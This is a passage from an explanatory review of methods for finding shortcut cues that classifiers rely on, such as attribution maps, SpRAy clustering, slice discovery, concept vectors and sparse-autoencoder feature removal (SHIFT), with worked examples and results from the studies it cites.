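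Pretraining on photographs was evidently not enough to make the first network base its predictions on the physics. The simulations probably helped because they contain the reflections but not necessarily the noise of a particular instrument. The second network was also trained more on diffraction patterns in general, so it's unclear from this comparison which of these made the difference.

A network trained on little data can still rely on the relevant parts of an image rather than the background. *Deep learning with reflection high-energy electron diffraction images to predict cation ratio* (2025) describes one such network, which estimates the share of strontium in thin films. Its maps showed high weight on the diffraction streaks and low weight on the background. They also helped the researchers find two simple measurements that correlate closely with the strontium share. Finding such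 measurements is a good way to follow up on a reassuring map, because people can check them without the network.

### Models trained without labels

Many image models learn without class labels. They turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other people use to build classifiers. A representation has no class score to explain, but attribution can show why the model represents two images as similar. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) does this with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that scores each pair of parts, one from each image.

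If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of two images is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. BiLRP runs ordinary LRP on each of these numbers for both images, multiplies the results for every pair of parts, one from each image, and adds up the products over $k$. Suppose the representation has only one number. The tag contributes 3 to it in the first X-ray and 2 in the second, and the lungs contribute 1 in each. The similarity is $(3+1) \times (2+1) = 12$. The pair of tags accounts for 6 of this, the pair of lungs for 1, and the two mixed pairs for 5.

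Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier built on the model's representation had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from one source correctly, but misclassified 40% of the negative images from the other source as positive, a rough figure because there were only 25 such images. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive images as similar because of text annotations on them. The method did not require information about which source an image came from.

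General-purpose models had similar problems:

| Model | Task | Original test images | Changed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | Fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Trucks | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Trained with labels | Fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

For the trucks, BiLRP had shown that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of some photographs, so the researchers added the logo to every test image. For the fish, the maps highlighted people instead of the fish, so the researchers kept only test images with people and rebalanced the classes.

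SimCLR and BarlowTwins used the truck where CLIP used the logo, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute it to the training objectives. CLIP learns to match images to text, and writing in an image often helps with this. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognize two crops of the same image as related, which they can do using only a person in the middle of the image. Removing the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 85.0%.

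Kauffmann and colleagues also examined anomaly detectors, which learn from normal products and flag items that look different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already compared the maps of several such detectors with outlines of the true defects and found that each detector was sometimes right for the wrong reason. Kauffmann and colleagues looked at a simple detector that scores an image by its distance from the most similar normal images. The maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background.

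A map of pixels could not show which property of the background mattered. The researchers therefore inserted one step that converts the image into frequencies, meaning patterns of coarse or fine variation, and another that converts it back. The two steps cancel out, so the detector's output stays the same, but LRP can assign scores to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the unexplained contribution came from high frequencies, the fine variation between neighboring pixels.

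This suggested that the detector would fail on smoother images. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such fine variation, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all images before they reached the detector removed nearly all of the loss in overall performance.

### A map shows where, not which property

A highlighted tag could mean that the network responds to the letters, their brightness, their position or the presence of something in the corner. The highlight's location narrows down the possibilities, but someone still has to edit each property separately to find out which ones affect the prediction.

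Highlights in a sensible place are harder to interpret and may wrongly reassure an expert. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray, including the lungs. A network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia could therefore produce maps that highlight the lungs, just as a network that detects the disease would.

Some cues have no location in the image. Suppose a network estimates bone age only from the average brightness of a film with $N$ pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a pixel of brightness $x_i$ a score of $x_i/N$, so the map is a faint copy of the film. Bones are bright on a radiograph, so the map highlights them even though the network does not use their shape. The scores are correct, since the bones contribute most of the brightness, but a radiologist would probably conclude that the network relies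 on bone shape.

Real datasets contain cues of this kind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions networks that detected cancer from the way a particular laboratory stained its tissue samples. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open X-ray dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. It found these differences with classifiers that each look for one kind of cue. The differences were absent from three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

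One remedy is to assign the scores to a different kind of property, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with frequencies, but this requires guessing which kind is relevant. Another is to generate altered images. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, but also different markers and lighter or darker borders. Such images show the direction of a change as well as its location. However, the generating networks learn every difference between the two sets of images, and a given classifier may use only some of them.

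Each map also covers only one prediction, so a cue that affects one film in a hundred is easy to miss in a few dozen maps. Some researchers therefore cluster large numbers of maps.

### Maps of randomized networks

A map can look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. Second, they compared the maps of a network trained on true labels with those of one trained on random labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should differ in both tests.

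Maps from the plain gradient changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backward, stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random. These maps mostly trace the edges in the picture, so they look plausible for almost any network. Integrated gradients fell in between, because its maps still looked like the input after randomization.

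Sundararajan and Taly replied in a 2018 note that the result for integrated gradients came from two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. For example, if a method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 5 and 10 score 0, 0, 5 and 10 in a trained network whose gradient is 1 everywhere. In a random network with gradients of −1, 2, −1.2 and −0.8, they score 0, 0, −6 and −8. Without the signs, the two maps rank the pixels in the same order, although the networks respond to the bright pixels in opposite ways. Sundararajan and Taly found no correlation between the maps of trained and random networks once they corrected for both choices. This result supports the signed scores, but not the common practice of displaying only their size.

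Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have a similar weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that several methods with modified backward rules produce maps that hardly depend on the later layers. One affected version of LRP passes back only positive contributions. Over many layers, this makes the result converge to the same pattern whatever the starting point, so the maps for two different classes can look nearly identical.

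Other replies questioned the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the results reflect the tasks more than the methods. If the object is the only thing in the picture, trained and random networks may both produce maps that highlight it. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes developers of LRP, concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods, for two reasons. First, randomizing a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and strongly active features there are likely to remain important to the output, so the maps should stay somewhat similar. Second, a method that returns meaningless noise can score very well, because noise in one map does not resemble noise in another.

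Despite these objections, attribution maps may still be useful for comparing networks. To test the bone-age network, one could train a second network on the same films with the tags removed, then compute maps for both networks on the same tagged film. If the tag stands out equally in both maps, the highlight comes from the white letters or the attribution method, and is not evidence that the first network learned to use the letters.

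## Grouping many explanations and errors to find unknown cues

A few dozen attribution maps can easily miss a cue that most inputs lack. Suppose that one hand radiograph in a hundred has a tag, and that the network uses the tag whenever it is there. Someone who looks at 40 random maps has a 67% chance of seeing no tagged radiograph, and would need to look at about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, they may see one odd map and dismiss it. Sensible-looking maps therefore cannot show that a network never uses a cue, as Delzer and Bender point out. Alternatively, software can compute maps for a whole dataset and group the similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

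### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a relevance map for every image of one class. It then shrinks the maps to the same small size, which makes the later steps faster and more robust.

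Next, it measures how similar the maps are. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two maps written as lists of numbers, a common choice is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and the value falls toward 0 as the maps become more different. The user sets how quickly it falls by choosing $\sigma$. The maps form a graph in which each map is a point and each link's strength is the similarity between the two maps it joins. Usually the method keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbors.

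The links form a matrix $S$. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each map's links. The *graph Laplacian* is

$$L = I - D^{-1}S.$$

If each map $i$ has a number $u_i$, multiplying $L$ by the list of these numbers gives, for each map, the difference between its number and the weighted average of its neighbors' numbers. These differences are small for eigenvectors of $L$ with small eigenvalues, so strongly linked maps get nearly the same number.

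Suppose the network relies on the tag in two of four films and on the wrist in the other two. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and maps of different kinds 0.05. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The first eigenvector gives all four maps the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second gives +1 to the tag maps and −1 to the wrist maps. The jump from 0.18 to 1.91, called an eigengap, indicates that there are two clusters.

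With real data, SpRAy keeps several eigenvectors, so each map becomes a short list of numbers. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups these lists. A person looks at the images and maps in each cluster, works out what they have in common, and decides whether the model should be using it. SpRAy clusters maps instead of images because images can resemble each other in ways the model ignores.

### The horse photographs

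The horse classifier mentioned earlier came from this work. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. It was trained on this collection. For the other, they took a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the collection's 2012 edition. The two models recognized horses about equally well on the 2007 test images, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

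The deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, but nobody had noticed this even though researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

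SpRAy sorted the classifier's horse maps into four clusters. One showed horses and riders, and another showed wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The remaining two showed the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones, presumably because the tag ends up in a different place when the maps have the same shape. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of cues.

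Single maps had already revealed the tag, so finding it again was mainly a check that the method works. The better evidence for SpRAy is a cue it found in the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of images that weren't square. In airplane photographs, the filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but the eigenvalues for airplanes had large gaps, which led the researchers to the cluster. Changing how they filled the borders then strongly affected the network's output.

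### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores each class by how far apart its clusters of maps are relative to the spread within them. To check the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. A high score was a good indicator that a class had a suspicious cue, but a low score did not guarantee that it had none.

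The clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark, mannequins wearing stoles, and mountain bikes inside a gray border. But a distinct cluster can be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, pointed to a questionable cue. People can use the score to decide which clusters to inspect first, but they still have to judge whether the cue is a problem.

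A cluster also does not show how much the cue affects the model's predictions. Anders and colleagues added several of the cues to all their validation images. The cutting pattern from pictures of jigsaw puzzles sharply reduced accuracy. The garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect, although its cluster was well separated from the rest and the maps highlighted it strongly. However, like the spurious score, accuracy does not capture shifts in confidence that leave the prediction unchanged.

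SpRAy can miss cues that matter. In a test with handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues colored a fifth of the images of one digit, trained a network, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. The network trained with colored 8s often mistook other digits of the same color for 8s. Yet the maps for colored and white 8s did not form separate groups, so the score did not reveal the cue.

They also tried a simpler method that uses a network's activations, rather than maps, to find unusual images. It was designed to detect backdoors, where someone puts a pattern on images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. With a small gray patch as the pattern, it found the altered images perfectly (AUC of 1.0). When the same patch was on a quarter of the genuine airplane images, the method did no better than chance, because those images still belonged to their labeled class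 and didn't stand out as the backdoored images had.

### How well the clusters match known groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions in 2026, on five datasets where they knew the cue in every image:

- **Squares:** the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the class is whether a person is smiling, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
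- **Blond:** the class is hair color, and the cue is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the class is whether tissue contains cancer, and the cue is a color cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the class is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, which depends on its layers of cells, and the cue is its size.

For all but the last, they used only 1,000 images, 500 in each class. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other had the opposite value, which left 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue was split evenly in one class, and only the other class had 10 exceptions. These exceptions form the rare groups that worst-group accuracy is meant to expose.

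The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to the rare groups and how many of those belonged there, which follows from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report:

| Dataset | Images in rare groups | Assigned by SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | no usable result | |
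| Blond, both versions | 20 and 10 | no usable result | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 20 | 11, in one class only | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

SpRAy worked well for background brightness, a simple cue that fills most of the image, and failed completely for gender. The watermark result is surprising because the method's main demonstration had been finding a tag in the corner of horse images. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. For the follicles, 63% to 97% of the images SpRAy placed in each group belonged there.

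Even the good results required a lot of human guidance. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They tried many settings, and the choice of network layer mattered most. An intermediate layer was best for the squares, while late layers were usually best for the more complex datasets. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced some of the groupings.

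However, some of the failures look like successes if the goal is to find unknown cues. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures from one hospital. In the sample, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. On the Blond dataset, SpRAy often grouped people by background color. Nobody had planted either cue. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on them, so both remain candidates.

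The quality of the groups matters because many methods for correcting a model rely on labels that mark which images have the cue. One such method penalizes the network for responding to the cue. On the symmetric Smiling dataset, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. On the follicles, it reached 79.8% with the true labels and 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Wrong labels may not fully explain such differences, since most of the datasets had only two validation images per rare group for choosing the settings, and some results improved with SpRAy's labels. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did best in six of nine comparisons and needs no group labels. It alters images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then determines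 whether the true class has changed too. In these tests the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so the method had expert help that the others lacked.

### Describing the explanations in words

With SpRAy, a person has to work out what each cluster means. SpRAy also compares maps by position, which is why the horse tag formed two clusters. Comparing by position is a bigger problem for sound, because the same cue can occur at any moment in a recording. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) avoids this problem by turning the explanations into text before grouping them.

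Their pipeline divides a recording into 0.1-second segments and masks different combinations of them to see how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important 10% of segments and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which answer questions about sound, then describe the remaining audio. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists up to five sounds that recur in that class but not in the others. The pipeline reports a sound only if it is listed from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

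To test this, Bolaños and colleagues selected real recordings in which two sounds occur together. In one dataset, for example, every recording of applause also contained laughter, and no recordings of other classes did. They treated a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. The effect was largest for liquid sounds, which were paired with female speech. Without the speech, the average of the recall on liquid sounds and the recall on other sounds fell from 84.7% to 57.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

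| Class | Planted cue | Learned as a shortcut | What the pipeline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | no | nothing about a clock |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four shortcuts. One of the six audio models gave the best description by recognizing the wind, but a rule requiring three models to agree removed its answer. The rule is meant to filter out sounds that a model reports but that aren't in the recording.

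Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the pipeline never flagged a planted cue for a classifier that had not learned it. It did flag other odd sounds, including "Beep" and "Explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. The explosion was probably the applause itself, and the beep may have been music that the masking had cut short. Someone who did not know the planted cue would have had to investigate both.

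### Grouping errors instead of explanations

Another way to find unknown cues is to start from the model's mistakes. A *slice* is a set of inputs that have something in common and on which the model does unusually badly. *Slice discovery* searches for these sets, whereas worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups beforehand. Some methods search recorded information about the inputs. Others represent each input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs are close together, and look for regions with many errors. Domino (2022) uses a representation shared by images and text, so it can describe a slice in words.

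Slice discovery gives different results from SpRAy even when the shortcut is the same. In the invented table of 1,000 radiographs, the network misclassified 40 of the 50 untagged pre-puberty films. Slice discovery should find these films, where relying on the tag fails. Clustering the maps, as SpRAy does, should find the 440 tagged pre-puberty films, nearly all of which the network classified correctly. Someone looking at the slice has to notice that the tag is missing, which is harder than noticing a highlighted tag.

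Slice discovery also works only if the network makes errors. If every pre-puberty film in the test data had a tag, there might be no errors to group, although the maps would still highlight the tag. Conversely, a map cannot show that a network relies on overall brightness, but errors may still be concentrated among unusually dark films. As with worst-group accuracy, a network can also do badly on a slice simply because the images are hard.

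The representation also has to capture the cue. If it leaves out a detail as small as a tag, the tagged and untagged films will be mixed together. Across all 490 pre-puberty films, the network makes 41 errors, or 8.4%, which hardly stands out from the overall rate of 5%. Small slices can also stand out by chance. Even if the error rate were 5% everywhere, about 9 in 100 random groups of ten films would contain two or more errors, so it is important to check a slice on new data.

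### Several shortcut groups in one model

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a slice does not reveal whether its errors come from one cue, several cues or a lack of relevant evidence. Their method combines maps with errors. It requires a known attribute, such as the patient's sex, so it cannot discover an unsuspected one, but it can find where in the image the attribute affects the model and whether this differs between images.

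The method compares three networks. The first is the one under examination, the second learned the same task from data balanced for the attribute, and the third learned to predict the attribute. For each image, the method divides the three maps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then removes from the first and third rankings whatever the second can predict, and calculates the correlation between the remainders $r_1$ and $r_3$:

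$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}(r_1, r_3).$$

A high value means that the examined network and the attribute network emphasize the same places beyond what the task would explain. The correlation is a sum over cells, so the method can map each cell's share of it. A similar calculation that swaps the second and third networks gives a map of evidence for the task. The method then groups these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can partly belong to several of them. A cell also counts toward the shortcut if both networks rank it lower than expected, so a bright cell does not always mean that both relied on it.

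Achara and colleagues applied this to five image datasets with deliberately skewed training data. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. The shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. In photographs of faces, the task was to recognize blond hair. The ten most typical images of one group were mostly of blond men, and the network got nine of them wrong.

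The groups also helped find errors in new images. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the images in the other half. The top 20% of the ranking contained far more than 20% of the errors.

Covering parts of the images gave less clear results. Covering the areas that supported the task lowered accuracy more than covering random areas in nearly all cases, so the task maps identify evidence that the networks need. Covering the shortcut areas often left accuracy intact, but it reduced the gap between the best and worst subgroups in some datasets and widened it in others. Weakening the networks' internal activations in shortcut areas while strengthening them in task areas worked better and generally reduced the gap.

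## Concepts and features inside the network

An attribution map that highlights the lungs does not show which property of the lungs the network responds to. To find out, people can examine the network's activations layer by layer, because a property that affects the output must also affect the activations somewhere.

### Probes

The simplest check is a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier trained to predict a cue from one layer's activations. One would run a few hundred tagged and untagged films through the bone-age network, record one layer's activations, and train the probe to tell the two kinds of film apart. If the probe does well on new films, the layer encodes the tag.

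The network may still ignore the tag. Imagine a layer with two activations, where $a_1$ rises with signs of an immature wrist and $a_2$ rises with the brightness of the tag. Two networks compute a score for pre-puberty from them:

$$h_A = 2a_1, \qquad h_B = 2a_1 + 3a_2.$$

A probe that reads $a_2$ detects the tag perfectly in both networks, but only network B uses it. The X-ray networks of Brown and colleagues showed the same difference between encoding age and using it.

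A probe can succeed even when the layer contains no trace of the cue itself. If most tagged films show young children, the probe can predict the tag fairly well from $a_1$ alone. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) criticize current concept-based methods for this reason in *ICON Decomposition*. These methods test concepts one at a time, checking whether each can be decoded from a layer, so they also flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other.

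### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a test of whether the output responds to the concept. The method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts with examples of a concept, such as 30 photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The *concept vector* $v_C$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept examples.

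Up to this point the method is a probe. The new step is to nudge the activations of an input $x$ in the direction of the concept and see how the score $h$ for a class changes. For a very small nudge, the change per unit is the gradient of the score times the concept vector:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C.$$

In the two invented networks, the direction for the tag is $(0, 1)$. The gradient is $(2, 0)$ in network A and $(2, 3)$ in network B, so the sensitivity to the tag is 0 in A and 3 in B. The sensitivity distinguishes the two networks, which the probe could not do.

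The TCAV score summarizes the sensitivities over all inputs $X_k$ of a class $k$:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}.$$

If nudging toward the tag raises the score on 180 of 200 pre-puberty films, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the increases, so 180 tiny ones count as much as 180 large ones.

Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if the images in each set have nothing in common. In network B the gradient is the same for every film, so almost any direction gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, and a single score of 1 is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. With that many runs, even a small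 deviation can pass the test. For example, scores with an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a t-value of about 4.5.

Repeating the test does not correct for flaws in the examples. Suppose the tagged films also show younger children than the random films, so the fitted direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Network A, which ignores the tag, now has a sensitivity of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ on every film and a TCAV score of 1. New random films would give the same result each time. Using the same films with and without the tag is cleaner, but anyone who can make such pairs can also run the editing test directly.

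Kim and colleagues suggest checking a concept vector by sorting other images by how well they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. TCAV also gave some unsurprising results for two widely used image classifiers, such as that red is important for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

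The examples can come from anywhere, so people can test concepts that nobody labeled in the training data. But someone has to name the concept first, so the tag won't be tested if nobody has noticed it. People could test a long list of candidates, such as scanner settings and patient groups, but the list would be hard to rank because, as Rane and colleagues point out, the scores of current methods are not comparable across layers or types of concept.

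### Spurious cues in single neurons

If each cue had its own neurons, people could inspect the neurons one by one without naming any cue in advance. Early evidence that cues have their own neurons was mixed. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) used attribution to find neurons that respond mostly to the background of a picture. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters), a linear classifier that used only the 50 neurons least responsive to the background had better worst-group accuracy than one that used all of them. In DINOv2, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them), the same kind of selection made the results worse. DINOv2's neurons differed less from each other, and most likely none was purely spurious or purely free of spurious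 information.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced the *neuron spurious score*, which uses explanation methods to measure how much a neuron depends on spurious features. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, it found that spurious features were only partly separate from other features, and that the degree of separation depended on the architecture. A network could still depend on a spurious cue even if all its neurons scored low, because small contributions from many neurons can add up. Partial separation also makes it hard to remove a shortcut by switching off neurons, since this also removes useful information carried by the same neurons.

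People can also examine larger parts of a transformer, such as *attention heads*, which move information from one part of the input to another. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces a bias in a chest X-ray model to particular heads. According to the paper, no earlier work was known to have identified the internal mechanism of a spurious correlation in a medical vision transformer, although researchers had documented such shortcuts in the behavior of medical models for years.

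### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It does this by representing each feature as a direction that involves several neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions. The resulting features can show what drives a model's output, as well as describe datasets.

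The autoencoder takes an activation vector $a$ and computes a longer list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero.

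Suppose a language model represents three properties of a biography with only two neurons. Hospital words have the direction $(1, 0)$, academic words $(0, 1)$, and female pronouns $(0.6, 0.8)$. A biography with many female pronouns but no hospital or academic words produces the activation $(1.2, 1.6)$. The autoencoder could reconstruct this perfectly from hospital words with strength 1.2 and academic words with strength 1.6, or from female pronouns alone with strength 2. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single correct feature. Viewed individually, the first neuron responds to both hospital words and female pronouns, and the second to both academic words and female pronouns.

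The autoencoder learns features without anyone specifying them in advance. People name the features afterwards, usually by reading texts that activate them strongly. This removes the main limitation of concept vectors, but people have to read through many features.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to remove a shortcut from a classifier, in a method they call SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the data gave no basis for choosing between gender and profession. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

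They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and already had sparse autoencoders for each of the model's layers. They then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's loss. Measuring this directly, by setting each feature to zero and rerunning the model, would take one run per feature, so they approximated it with integrated gradients, the method described earlier for pixels, applied here to feature strengths. They found 67 features with a substantial effect.

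Next, they looked at the texts that most activated each feature and the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and retested the classifier. In an optional last step, they trained it further on the same biased data.

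The table compares the result with several alternatives. The second column shows how often the predictions would have been right if the task had been to predict gender. On the balanced test set, 50% means the predictions carry no information about gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
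| 55 neurons removed, using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was much better at recognizing gender than profession. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and after further training the classifier was about as accurate on average as one trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, whose only input is how closely a text matches a list of concept vectors, did worse.

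The methods in two rows used gender labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT did not have, to choose what to remove. Removing neurons this way still left much of the bias. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because essentially none were interpretable. Removing features chosen with the labels matched SHIFT's average accuracy, but gave a worst-group accuracy 13.1 percentage points lower than SHIFT's, so human judgment was at least as good a guide as the labels.

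The method does not require anyone to know the cue in advance, but the researchers in this test did know it because they had selected the biographies. Gender is also easy to recognize in a list of texts. A feature for the texture that one brand of scanner leaves on an X-ray would be much harder to name and judge. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a cue in the missed part would not appear as a readable feature.

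### Spurious correlation removal as a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ its accuracy after removing the features, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept. With the profession accuracies in the table, SHIFT scores

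$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86,$$

so it achieved 86% of the possible improvement. Removing neurons with the help of gender labels scores 0.44. Because the score uses average accuracy, removing features with the help of gender labels also scores 0.86, despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

To automate the human step, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate how strongly each feature relates to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model often missed real connections. They also offer a faster version without the language model, which picks the features that best predict the spurious cue. That version needs labels for the cue, so a high score shows that an autoencoder isolates a known cue well, but not that a person reading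 the features would have found it.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the same score as one of eight measures to compare more than 200 autoencoders. For most designs, autoencoders with more features did worse at removing spurious correlations. One likely reason is that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so removing a fixed number leaves more of the concept behind. However, larger autoencoders still did worse when the number of features removed was varied.

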